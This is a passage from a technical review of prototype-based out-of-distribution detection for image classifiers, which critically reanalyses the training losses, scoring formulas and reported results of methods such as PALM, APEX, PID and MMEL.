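| BIC | 0 | 0.013 | 30.10% | 92.60% |

The results are too weak to support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that matching the number of prototypes to each class is the "cornerstone" of the method's success. Shuffling the numbers among the classes destroys the match but worsens performance by only 0.71 points, less than the spread of 1.29 points between runs. About four fifths of the improvement over PALM remains after shuffling, even though a simple class may then have the number meant for a complex one.

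The table also gives reason to doubt that collisions are the main cause of detection errors. FPR95 falls with the number of collisions, but AUROC doesn't consistently improve. All three methods with random or shuffled numbers have fewer than half as many collisions as PALM, yet each has a slightly lower AUROC. The count of zero collisions with the BIC numbers also depends on the 8° cutoff. The lowest separation score with those numbers, 0.013, corresponds to an angle of about 9°, just above the cutoff, compared with 7° for the shuffled numbers. In both cases, at least two prototypes of different classes almost coincide.

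APEX uses outside knowledge from DINOv2 that PALM and CIDER lack. This makes the comparison uneven, although the new network gets only one small number per class from DINOv2. The shuffled version loses DINOv2's information about which classes are complex, so that information adds at most about 0.7 points on the reported averages.

Those averages are uncertain. Peng and colleagues' FPR95 figures for the five collections with the BIC numbers average 28.10%, not 30.10%. If the lower figure is correct, the advantage over shuffled numbers grows to 2.7 points, about twice the spread between runs, and the case for matching is stronger. But each of the five figures is within 0.12 points of the result Lu and colleagues published for PALM with six prototypes per class, so the improvement over PALM depends on which PALM result is used for comparison. The next table gives FPR95 on three tests.

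| Familiar data and test | PALM, as published by Lu and colleagues | PALM, as listed by Peng and colleagues | BIC numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, usual five collections | 28.02% | 33.41% | 30.10% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 64.40% | 66.48% | 63.87% |
| ImageNet-100 | 33.17% | 33.89% | 32.68% |

Choosing the number of prototypes for each class by BIC improves on Lu and colleagues' figures by about half a percentage point on the last two tests and not at all on the first. Compared with their three-run average of 31.34%, the improvement on the first test would be 1.2 points. BIC may help a little, but these results do not establish that it does.

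### Splitting and deleting prototypes during training

PID, short for "prototype birth and death", adjusts the number of prototypes while the network is learning and needs no outside network. It splits a prototype if the examples in its sub-cluster vary too much:

$$v_{c,k} > \lambda\, \bar{v}_c$$

Here $v_{c,k}$ is the variance of the sub-cluster and $\bar{v}_c$ is the average variance of the sub-clusters in the same class. The default $\lambda$ is 2.0. If a class has three sub-clusters with variances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.13, the average is 0.06. The largest variance is about 2.2 times the average, which exceeds $\lambda$, so PID splits that sub-cluster's prototype.

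The rule compares sub-clusters only within a class. If all the sub-clusters of lamps are equally wide, none exceeds twice the average width, and PID splits none of them, however wide they are. Splitting therefore depends more on how much the sub-clusters in a class differ in width than on how varied the class is as a whole.

PID deletes a prototype if it is less than 2.5 times as far from the nearest prototype of another class as from the nearest one of its own. This ratio is its boundary score:

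$$B_{c,k} = \frac{\min_{j \neq c,\; l}\, (1 - \mu_{c,k} \cdot \mu_{j,l})}{\min_{l \neq k}\, (1 - \mu_{c,k} \cdot \mu_{c,l})}$$

The numerator is the same as APEX's separation score. A leopard prototype with a similarity of 0.99 to a tiger prototype has a numerator of 0.01, so PID keeps it only if another leopard prototype is within about 5° of it. PID can therefore remove most colliding prototypes without a preset number of prototypes per class.

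PID's developers say that deletion also removes redundant prototypes, but the formula gives these prototypes higher scores, which makes PID more likely to keep them. Suppose two lamp prototypes are 5° apart, a third is 60° from both, and the nearest prototype of another class is 90° from all three. The two near-duplicates each score about 263 and the third scores 2, so PID keeps the near-duplicates and deletes the third, even though it may be the only prototype that represents an unusual kind of lamp.

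Training alternates between splitting prototypes and deleting them, with 50 passes through the training data for each. In the run plotted in the PID paper, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 between passes 200 and 250, then fell to 168 by pass 300, an average of fewer than two for each of the 100 classes. If every class keeps at least one prototype, at least 32 classes have exactly one.

This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that PALM improved with more prototypes and did worst with one per class. Perhaps prototypes matter mainly while the embedding is forming. Having many prototypes may help the network find groups within a class, and removing most of them later may help it pull those groups together. PID scores test images with the Mahalanobis score, which uses class means, so it does not need the deleted prototypes. Training a network with the final 168 prototypes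 from the start would help show whether the number itself matters or the way PID reaches it, but PID's published ablations don't include this experiment.

### How much PID gains

On CIFAR-100, PID has an average FPR95 of 25.27%, with a spread of 1.43 points between runs, while the same comparison lists PALM at 33.41%. More than half of this 8-point difference comes from iSUN, where PID wrongly accepts 18% of the images and PALM 42%, and most of the rest comes from Textures. On SVHN, Places365 and LSUN, PID is better by about 2 points or less. Lu and colleagues' own run of PALM had an FPR95 of only 29% on iSUN, so part of PID's large gain there is due to a weak PALM result in this comparison. PID's overall lead over PALM is between 3 and 6 points when Lu and colleagues' averages are used instead.

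PID wrongly accepts an average of 63.6% of near-OOD inputs, compared with 66.5% for PALM. About four fifths of that improvement comes from the resized ImageNet pictures. When CIFAR-10 is the unfamiliar data, PID wrongly accepts 90% of the images, about the same as PALM.

PID's result also depends strongly on the threshold for splitting:

| $\lambda$ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 (default) | 2.1 | 2.2 |
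|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 34.71% | 33.44% | 36.70% | 25.27% | 38.56% | 42.17% |

Changing $\lambda$ from 2.0 to 1.9 adds more than 11 points. At every value except 2.0, PID does no better than the PALM result in its own comparison. An engineer could find the right value only by testing on unfamiliar inputs, and that value may not work for others.

Changing PID's deletion threshold from its default also raises FPR95 by at least 3.7 points, although the PID paper calls the threshold robust. Thresholds of 2.4 and 2.6 give 31% and 33%, while 2.3 and 2.7, which are farther from the default, both give 29%. If the threshold had a smooth effect, the values nearest the default should do better than those farther away. The irregular results suggest that training varies more than the reported spread, and that the default settings may owe part of their advantage to luck. Detection also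 gets much worse when the waiting time between changes moves away from its default of five passes.

### The unexplained baseline

The developers also trained PID without one or both of its steps.

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting or deletion | 43.04% | 89.82% |
| Deletion only | 41.20% | 90.43% |
| Splitting only | 34.42% | 91.28% |
| Both | 25.27% | 93.93% |

Deletion alone lowers FPR95 by less than 2 points, and splitting alone by almost 9. Together they lower it by 18, so deletion seems to help mainly after splitting has created many prototypes.

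Without splitting or deletion, PID has a fixed number of prototypes and closely resembles PALM, yet its FPR95 is almost 10 points higher than the 33.41% listed for PALM. Some other difference between the methods must explain this gap. Their contrastive losses differ slightly, but this can hardly be the explanation, since PALM's FPR95 rose by less than 6 points when Lu and colleagues removed its contrastive loss altogether. The starting positions of the prototypes probably don't explain the gap either. When Lu and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, PALM's FPR95 rose by only 2.7 points, to 30.69%.

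Temperature could have a large enough effect to be the cause, because halving or doubling it raised PALM's FPR95 by more than 20 points. Starting with fewer prototypes could also be the cause. Only a test that changes one of these at a time could show which is responsible. The two steps may mostly repair a weakness that PALM does not have, so the 18 points overstate what they would add to a well-tuned PALM.

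### An infinite number of prototypes

*Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that no finite set of prototypes can fully capture the variation within a class. Its method, DPL, instead represents each class by a continuous distribution from which unlimited prototypes can be drawn. The training loss requires an average over infinitely many prototypes, which DPL computes with an exact formula instead of sampling.

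The idea is easiest to see from PALM's class probability. If all the weights are equal, the contribution of a class is proportional to the average of $e^{z \cdot \mu/\tau}$ over its prototypes. As the number of prototypes grows, this average approaches the expected value over the distribution they come from. For a Gaussian with mean $m_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z \cdot \mu/\tau}\big] = \exp\!\left( \frac{z \cdot m_c}{\tau} + \frac{z^{\top} \Sigma_c\, z}{2\tau^2} \right)$$

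This is the moment-generating function of a Gaussian, a standard result in probability theory. *Joint Contrastive Learning with Infinite Possibilities* (2020) had already used it to derive an exact formula for a contrastive loss with infinitely many samples.

The first term in the exponent is the usual similarity to a prototype. The second increases with the variance of the prototypes in the direction of the image. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.7 to the class mean and the temperature is 0.1. If the prototypes have a variance of 0.01 in the direction of the image, the exponent rises from 7 to 7.5, as if the similarity were 0.75. A variance of 0.04 raises it to 9, as if the similarity were 0.9.

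*Angular Gaussian Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Electrocardiogram Arrhythmia Diagnosis* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that the bonus depends on direction only if the covariance does. If a class varies equally in every direction, all embeddings of length one get the same bonus. The distribution then changes how classes compare with one another but gives no information about the shape of a class.

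Modeling each class as a distribution instead of a set of separate prototypes still requires choosing how much detail to give each class. In 128 dimensions, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has 8,384 parameters, as many numbers as about 65 prototypes. With a diagonal matrix it has 256, as many as two prototypes. All 8,384 parameters of the full version have to be estimated from the same 500 images per class.

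A single Gaussian also has only one peak. If it represents desk lamps at 0° and floor lamps at 80°, its peak is at 40°, where the microphone stand lies. It describes smooth variation, such as lamps of gradually increasing height, better than separate kinds of lamp. A mixture of several Gaussians could represent the two kinds and the gap between them, but someone would have to decide how many Gaussians each class needs.

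## From prototypes to a score for a test input

A method can train with sub-class prototypes without using them to score test inputs. PALM and PID, for example, learn up to several hundred prototypes, but neither compares a test image with any of them.

### Two embeddings in one network

PALM defines its prototypes and losses on $z$, a 128-dimensional vector that a small extra network computes from $h$, the 512-dimensional output of the penultimate layer. At test time, Lu and colleagues drop $z$ and measure distance on $h$, which they describe as standard practice. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* does the same for PID. Because the prototypes have 128 dimensions and $h$ has 512, a score computed on $h$ cannot use the learned prototypes directly.

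A detector could still use the sub-clusters by grouping the training images by their nearest prototype and averaging $h$ within each group, but neither paper describes this step. Both name the usual Mahalanobis score, which has one mean per class, and the instructions in Lu and colleagues' code repository give no other definition. The distance formula that Peng and colleagues give for APEX explicitly uses one mean per class and one covariance matrix for all classes.

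Sub-clusters can therefore affect this distance only through the class means and the covariance. Suppose that, along one direction of $h$, desk lamps lie a distance $a$ to one side of the lamp mean and floor lamps a distance $a$ to the other. Each sub-cluster has a variance of $\sigma^2$, as do the other $C - 1$ classes, which are not split. If all classes are equally large, the shared variance is $\sigma^2 + a^2/C$, and a typical lamp of either kind gets a squared distance along this direction of

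$$\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2 + a^2/C}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $a = 3$ and 100 classes, this is $9/1.09 \approx 8.3$. An unfamiliar object halfway between the two kinds gets 0. With one mean per sub-cluster and a variance of 1, a typical lamp would instead get 0 and the object would get 9.

A difference of 8 or 9 is small in 512 dimensions. The squared distance to the correct class mean, averaged over the training images, equals the number of dimensions, and for Gaussian embeddings its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. A split along one direction therefore hardly changes the ranking, so a single mean can work reasonably well for a class with sub-clusters, although splits along many directions would matter more.

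Some detectors include the sub-clusters in the test score. *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling* (2023) fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class and combines several Mahalanobis-based measures into one score. Scoring PALM's embeddings the same way would show whether the sub-clusters contain information that the class means lack.

PALM's training fixes the length of $z$ but not of $h$, on which the distance is measured. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that embedding lengths vary strongly in many ImageNet classifiers, which violates the assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Scaling the embeddings to length one before computing the distance needs no prototypes, and it improved detection consistently across 44 models.

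### How APEX rates a class

Peng and colleagues consider the split between training and scoring a flaw because the detector discards information from training about the quality of each prototype. APEX keeps the class-level distance but divides it by a number that depends on the class's prototypes.

APEX first rates the cohesion of each prototype, which is its average cosine similarity to the training images in its sub-cluster $S_{c,k}$:

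$$Q_C(\mu_{c,k}) = \frac{1}{|S_{c,k}|} \sum_{i \in S_{c,k}} \mu_{c,k} \cdot z_i$$

APEX adds the separation score $Q_S$, which is 1 minus the prototype's similarity to the nearest prototype of another class. The sum $Q = Q_C + Q_S$ is the prototype's quality. APEX tracks these values with a moving average during training.

The next formula combines the qualities of all $K_c$ prototypes of a class into one confidence:

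$$\text{Conf}(c) = \tau_q \log \sum_{k=1}^{K_c} e^{Q(\mu_{c,k})/\tau_q}$$

The confidence is a smooth version of the maximum quality over the prototypes. It is close to the quality of the best prototype when the temperature $\tau_q$ is low, and the other prototypes contribute more as $\tau_q$ increases.

Finally, APEX computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c(x)$ from the test image's embedding $h$ to each class mean, divides it by a factor that grows with the confidence of the class, and takes the smallest result:

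$$S(x) = \min_c \frac{d_c(x)}{1 + \alpha\, \text{Conf}(c)}$$

A lower score means a more familiar input. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and Peng and colleagues use 0.5.

Here is an example with invented values for two classes. The lamp prototypes are far from other classes, while one leopard prototype almost coincides with a tiger prototype.

| Prototype | Cohesion | Separation | Quality |
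|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Floor lamp | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Leopard, near tiger | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Leopard, other | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

At $\tau_q = 0.1$, the confidence is 1.71 for lamps and 0.94 for leopards. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the divisors are 1.86 and 1.47. An image with a squared distance of 550 from the lamp mean gets a score of 296, and one at the same distance from the leopard mean gets 375. If the detector accepts scores up to 320, it accepts the first image and rejects the second.

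### A different threshold for each class

Cohesion and separation describe the trained classes, so the divisors are the same for every test image. With a threshold of $t$, the detector accepts an image if at least one class satisfies

$$d_c(x) \le t\,\big(1 + \alpha\, \text{Conf}(c)\big)$$

The correction in effect gives each class its own threshold on the ordinary distance. In the example, the threshold is 594 for lamps and 470 for leopards. If all classes had the same confidence, the correction would rescale every score equally and leave FPR95 and AUROC unchanged.

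The accepted region around each class grows or shrinks, but its centre and shape stay the same. If the class mean falls in a gap, a test image located exactly there still gets the best possible score, because dividing a distance of 0 by any factor gives 0. APEX therefore uses sub-class prototypes in its score without checking whether the test image is near one.

A score can instead use more information from the input itself. According to *MahaVar* (2026), an input's distances to all the class means form a pattern with a sharp minimum, and this pattern contains information that the smallest distance alone does not. Suppose one image has squared distances of 500, 1,400 and 1,500 to three class means, and another has 500, 540 and 560. If both images are nearest to the same class and the three classes have equal confidence, APEX gives them the same score. *MahaVar* separates them by using the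 variance of the distances. The ratio of the nearest distance to the second-nearest would also separate them.

APEX's confidence also depends on the number of prototypes. If all $K_c$ prototypes of a class have the same quality $Q$, the formula gives

$$\text{Conf}(c) = Q + \tau_q \log K_c$$

A class with six equally good prototypes has a confidence 0.18 higher than a class with one at $\tau_q = 0.1$, and 1.79 higher at $\tau_q = 1$. APEX gives more prototypes to classes that look more complex before training, so complexity alone can enlarge the accepted region. Adding a prototype, however bad, can never lower the confidence. Deleting the leopard prototype that lies near the tigers would reduce the leopard class's confidence from 0.94 to 0.90, even though the separation score is supposed to penalise such collisions.

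Peng and colleagues argue that a cohesive, well-separated class should have more influence on nearby inputs because the model's judgement is more reliable near such a class. This gives the class a larger accepted region, which isn't obviously right. The images of a cohesive class lie close together, so they fit in a smaller region. The space around an isolated class also contains few familiar images, so an input there is more likely to be unfamiliar. The correction can still help if unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near poorly separated classes, since shrinking those regions would then remove more errors than enlarging the others adds.

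### How much the correction gains

Peng and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-100, removing each part of the quality score in turn. The figures are averages over the usual five collections.

| Correction | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.10% | 92.60% |
| Cohesion only | 29.85% | 92.79% |
| Separation only | 29.62% | 92.86% |
| Cohesion and separation | 29.32% | 92.91% |

The full correction lowers FPR95 by 0.78 points, which removes 78 of the roughly 3,000 false acceptances per 10,000 unfamiliar images. Separation alone lowers it by 0.48 points and cohesion alone by 0.25. The standard deviation of FPR95 across training runs is 1.29 points without the correction and 1.37 with it, so retraining can easily change the result by more than the correction does.

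The gain could be real despite the spread between runs. The correction requires no retraining, so a researcher can apply both scores to the same network, and a good or bad run affects both. FPR95 also fell on all five collections, and on all four in the ImageNet-100 test, which suggests a real but very small improvement. The difference within each run would settle the question, but Peng and colleagues report only the spread of each average.

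The size of the gain is also uncertain because the reported averages give 0.78 points, while the figures for the five collections give 0.40. The gains on the other tests are similar, at 0.54 points on near-OOD inputs (to 63.33%) and 0.25 points on ImageNet-100 (to 32.43%).

Values of the strength $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results, while 0.1 and 1.0 did worse. A weak correction barely changes the ordinary score, and a strong one makes the thresholds very unequal. In the lamp and leopard example, the lamp limit is 7% higher than the leopard limit at $\alpha = 0.1$, 26% higher at 0.5 and 40% higher at 1.0.

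The complete APEX method achieves 29.32%, which is 4.1 points better than the PALM result in the APEX paper's own comparison. Most of that improvement comes from training. APEX is still 1.3 points worse than Lu and colleagues' best published result for PALM, which used no correction.

### Applying the correction to CIDER

The correction seems much more effective on CIDER. Peng and colleagues replaced CIDER's score with their own and report that FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 46.97% to 43.36% and AUROC rose from 87.21% to 88.29%. They take this as evidence that the correction also works with other prototype methods.

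However, CIDER normally uses the kNN score, while APEX's score contains a Mahalanobis distance, so switching to APEX's score changes the distance as well as adding the correction. Switching from kNN to Mahalanobis alone lowered FPR95 by 2.5 points in Ming and colleagues' test of CIDER. If the effect were the same here, the correction would account for about 1.1 of the 3.6 points. This is only a rough estimate because the two results come from different training runs. Applying the plain Mahalanobis score to the same CIDER network would isolate the correction's effect.

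The test also provides no evidence about sub-clusters, because CIDER has only one prototype per class and the confidence is therefore $Q$. If the class prototypes were evenly spaced, as in Zou and colleagues' method, the separation score would be the same for every class, and only cohesion could change the thresholds.

### Combining neighbours with cluster centres

Li, Chang and Chen (2024), in *Learning Multi-Manifold Embedding for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measure how far the test image is from both individual training images and cluster centres. Their method, MMEL, trains a network that has two projections, using an ordinary classification loss alongside a separate objective for each projection. One projection places embeddings on a hypersphere and uses CIDER's losses. The other uses a contrastive loss and places embeddings in hyperbolic space, which suits tree-like groupings because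 its volume grows quickly with distance.

As in PALM, the projections shape the network during training, but the score uses the penultimate layer. Let $\hat h$ be that embedding scaled to length one, $\hat h_{(k)}$ the $k$-th nearest training embedding, and $m_{(j)}$ the $j$-th nearest cluster centre. The score is

$$S(x) = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \lVert \hat h - m_{(j)} \rVert^2$$

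with $k = 300$ and $p = 3$. A higher score means a less familiar input. Both terms depend on the position of the test image, unlike APEX's correction.

Averaging the squared distances to the nearest three centres is an odd choice if each class has only one centre, as in CIDER's losses, because at least two of the three then belong to other classes. Suppose all the centres have length one, and a lamp has a similarity of 0.9 to its own centre and 0.1 to the next two. Its squared distances are 0.2, 1.8 and 1.8, with an average of 1.27. An unfamiliar object with a similarity of 0.5 to three centres has a lower average, 1.00, so it seems more familiar than the lamp by the centre term alone. If the nearest-neighbour term is 0.3 for the lamp and 1.1 for the object, the full scores are still in the correct order, at 1.57 for the lamp and 2.10 for the object. With several centres per class, the nearest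 three could all belong to lamps, and the centre term would better measure whether the object fits that class.

Li and colleagues compared three scores on the same CIFAR-100 network. They tested on the usual five collections and a resized version of LSUN. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Score | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | LSUN resized | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
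| Mahalanobis | 12.28 | 77.23 | 21.20 | 77.35 | 80.61 | 63.99 | 55.44 |
| kNN | 17.14 | 76.71 | 24.42 | 62.18 | 61.46 | 34.82 | 46.12 |
| kNN and centres | 13.98 | 75.05 | 20.13 | 58.09 | 58.09 | 31.44 | 42.61 |

Adding the centres improves on kNN for all six collections and lowers the average by 3.5 points. The identical figures for resized LSUN and iSUN are probably a copying error, but the reported average implies that the correct value is only about a point lower. Since all three rows use the same network, differences in training cannot explain the gain. Li and colleagues measured 52.35% for CIDER with kNN, so about 6 of MMEL's 10 points of improvement over CIDER come from training and the rest from the score.

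The Mahalanobis score is 9 points worse than kNN on this network, whereas it was 2 points better on PALM's network. It does well on SVHN but accepts almost twice as many Textures images as kNN. Li and colleagues suggest that distance to a class centre works for inputs that are plainly different but fails on harder ones. The contrast with PALM shows that the best score depends on the embedding, so the Mahalanobis score used in PALM, PID and APEX may not suit a network trained in another way.

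### Class prototypes at several layers

All the scores so far use a single layer. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) uses several layers of an ordinary, unchanged classifier. It needs only a labelled sample of familiar images, from which it computes one prototype per class at each layer.

An intermediate layer of an image network produces a grid of numbers for each of its channels, which respond to different visual patterns. The method averages each grid to get one number per channel and scales the resulting vector to length one. The prototype $p_{\ell,c}$ is the mean of these vectors over the images of class $c$ at layer $\ell$, again scaled to length one. For a test image with vectors $v_\ell(x)$ at $L$ layers, the familiarity score is

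$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \max_c \; v_\ell(x) \cdot p_{\ell,c}$$

The score takes the highest class similarity at each layer and averages these values over the layers. Suppose a microphone stand has similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 to the lamp prototypes at three layers, and 0.85, 0.90 and 0.72 to the clock prototypes. The highest values are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.72, so the score is 0.86, even though the stand's average similarity to each class is only 0.82. An input can therefore score well by resembling different classes at different layers. Averaging over the layers before choosing the class would require a high average similarity to a single class.

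Gul and colleagues found that using the network's last three stages worked better than using only the last, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the familiar data. Weighting the three stages equally worked better than favouring any one of them. On CIFAR-100, about 5% of the training data, or 25 images per class, provided most of the benefit, with small further gains as the share rose to about 25%.

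The results depend strongly on how much the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. The next table compares the method's FPR95, in percent, with that of the softmax baseline. DenseNet-100 is another common image network.

| Familiar data | Network | Unfamiliar data | Softmax baseline | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 46.3 | 50.3 |
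| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | SVHN | 17.7 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 83.0 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | SVHN | 52.7 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 62.2 | 79.2 |

The method removes more than half of the baseline's errors in every case when the unfamiliar images are house numbers. It is worse than the baseline in three of four cases when they come from the other CIFAR dataset. A likely reason is that earlier layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish house numbers from CIFAR images but don't distinguish an unknown animal photographed in the same style.

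The results on ImageNet fit this explanation. With a ResNet-50 network, Prototype Fusion wrongly accepted 20% of the Textures images, compared with 53% for the Mahalanobis score. On photographs of places, both wrongly accepted 66%.

One of the paper's averages overstates Prototype Fusion's performance. For DenseNet-100 trained on CIFAR-100, the paper lists an average FPR95 of 35.1%, but the two values in the table average 48.5%. It also lists 40.2% for ESOOD, an earlier detector that uses several layers, but its two values average 48.0%. With the corrected averages, ESOOD has the lower error rate.

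Leaving the network unchanged avoids further training but gives no opportunity to improve the embedding. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, PALM wrongly accepted 3% of house-number images, while Prototype Fusion with ResNet-18 accepted 22%. PALM did worse on CIFAR-10 images, accepting 87% compared with 80% for Prototype Fusion. The comparison is not exact because PALM used the larger ResNet-34, but training with sub-class prototypes did not give it an advantage on CIFAR-10, whose images most resemble the familiar ones.

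## Arranging prototypes by a class hierarchy

Every score described so far leads to a yes-or-no answer. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a detector may reject both a dog, which resembles the known classes wolf and fox, and a house number, which resembles no known class, without distinguishing between them. *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds* (Peng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a three-way task in which the system labels each input ID, near-OOD or far-OOD. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) goes further and names the known group to which an unknown input belongs. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that encounters a unicycle can act on the label "slow-moving vehicle" but can do little with "unknown".

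Both approaches require knowing which classes are related. CIFAR-100 provides this information by grouping its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. For instance, bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves are large carnivores, while lamps and clocks are household electrical devices. If the prototypes of related classes lie close together, an image of an unknown animal should land near the prototypes of known animals, and an image of a house number should land far from all prototypes.

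### A loss that gathers related classes

Peng, Mao and colleagues start from PALM and add a hierarchical prototype loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hier}} = -\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{\mu_{c,k} \cdot p/\tau_h}}{e^{\mu_{c,k} \cdot p/\tau_h} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{\mu_{c,k} \cdot n/\tau_h}}$$

For each prototype $\mu_{c,k}$, the set $P$ contains the prototypes of the other classes in its superclass, and $N$ contains the prototypes of the classes in all other superclasses. With six prototypes per class, a lamp prototype has 24 prototypes in $P$ and 570 in $N$. The loss falls when the lamp prototype moves toward the clock and telephone prototypes or away from the leopard and rose prototypes.

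PALM's own contrastive loss pushes lamps away from clocks, so the two losses pull in opposite directions. Peng, Mao and colleagues give them equal weight and describe the result as a controlled tension. A simplified case shows how uneven it can be. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of $a$ to all 24 prototypes in $P$ and $b$ to all 570 in $N$, and both losses use the same temperature $\tau$. If $a = b$, the new loss pulls on each related prototype about 25 times as strongly as PALM's loss pushes. The forces balance only when

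$$a - b = \tau \ln \frac{570}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 4.8\,\tau$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the cosine similarity between related classes would end up 0.48 higher than between unrelated ones. At 0.5, which PALM uses for its contrastive loss, the gap would have to be 2.4, but cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2. The two losses alone would then merge each superclass into a point, and only the loss for classifying the training images would keep lamps apart from clocks.

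This pull acts on the prototypes already most likely to collide, since PALM's known collisions, such as leopard with tiger, are between classes in the same superclass.

### Three measures of a test image

At test time the method computes three numbers from the embedding $z$, which its developers call the Semantic Surprise Vector:

$$S_{\text{conf}} = \sqrt{(z-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}, \qquad S_{\text{novel}} = \lVert z - \mu_{(1)} \rVert, \qquad S_{\text{ambig}} = \frac{\lVert z - \mu_{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu_{(2)} \rVert}$$

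Conformity is the test image's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, using a single mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for all classes. Novelty is its distance to the nearest prototype, $\mu_{(1)}$. Ambiguity is that distance divided by the distance to $\mu_{(2)}$, the nearest prototype of any other class, and approaches 1 when two classes fit equally well. Unlike the scores of PALM and PID, novelty and ambiguity compare the test image with the sub-class prototypes themselves.

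The following invented similarities show how the last two measures work together.

| Image | Similarity to nearest prototype | Similarity to nearest prototype of another class | Novelty | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (known) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| House number | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

Ambiguity separates the wolf from the other two images, and novelty separates the dog from the house number. None of the three measures uses superclasses, so an image halfway between leopard and tiger is as ambiguous as one halfway between leopard and lamp. The hierarchy can therefore affect the result only by changing where the network places its embeddings.

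### Learning to tell near from far

The three numbers go to LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees into one classifier. The network and the three measures need only familiar images, but LightGBM needs examples labelled "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" to learn to predict those labels. The complete system therefore needs some form of OOD data, which PALM does not. If those examples come from the same collections as the test images, the classifier also learns where this network puts CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers in particular.

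Peng, Mao and colleagues tested the system with CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD. They report macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results, so higher is better. They also define a normalised risk, with a penalty of 5 for calling a near-OOD input familiar and 6 for calling a far-OOD input familiar. A system that accepts everything has a risk of 1. The table compares LightGBM with K-means, which groups inputs without using labels.

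| Network | Macro F1, K-means | Macro F1, LightGBM | Risk, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.437 |
| PALM | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.427 |
| SSD+ | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.364 |
| With hierarchical loss | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.327 |

With LightGBM, the hierarchical loss raises macro F1 from PALM's 0.43 to 0.53, and the number of near-OOD images mistaken for familiar ones falls from 4,041 to 2,778. With K-means, the same network does worse than PALM, so the advantage on this task depends on a classifier that has seen labelled examples of all three kinds.

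The fall in mistaken near-OOD images is not comparable with an FPR95 because the system does not have to accept 95% of familiar images. If the test used all 10,000 images from each CIFAR set and all 26,032 from SVHN, the published risk and an F1 of 0.50 for the ID label imply that the system accepted at most about 73% of familiar images.

The improvement extends to other test collections. Across 20 combinations of near-OOD and far-OOD sets, the hierarchical network had a lower risk than PALM in 17, by about 0.06 on average. Two of the three exceptions had Places365 as the far-OOD set.

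### Are related classes closer together?

The paper's measurements don't support its geometric explanation for these gains, which is that the hierarchical loss gives the embedding an order that PALM's embedding lacks.

| Average over all pairs | PALM | With hierarchical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between prototypes, same superclass | 68.64° | 48.86° |
| Angle between prototypes, different superclasses | 71.07° | 49.85° |
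| Distance within a class | 0.454 | 0.360 |
| Distance between classes, same superclass | 1.1670 | 0.8650 |
| Distance between classes, different superclasses | 1.1684 | 0.8632 |

The hierarchical network's two angles differ by only 1.0° (2%), less than the 2.4° (3.5%) between the PALM angles that Peng, Mao and colleagues call nearly identical and take as a sign of a flat arrangement. By the distance measure, classes from different superclasses are slightly closer together than related ones, when they should be farther apart.

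All the classes moved closer together, including those that the new loss was meant to separate. Nearly all pairs are about 50° apart, so every prototype lies within roughly 40° of a common direction, compared with about 55° for PALM. An input outside this smaller region is easy to recognise as unfamiliar without any knowledge of superclasses.

The tests of individual measures fit this explanation. Conformity ignores classes, and by itself it gives a macro F1 of 0.48 on the hierarchical network and 0.40 on PALM's. Conformity and novelty together reach 0.5300, and adding ambiguity raises this only to 0.5304. Retraining the network with the 100 classes randomly assigned to superclasses would show whether the hierarchy contributes anything. The published ablation only removes the loss, and its figures for that version are identical to PALM's.

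### Why trees fit in hyperbolic space

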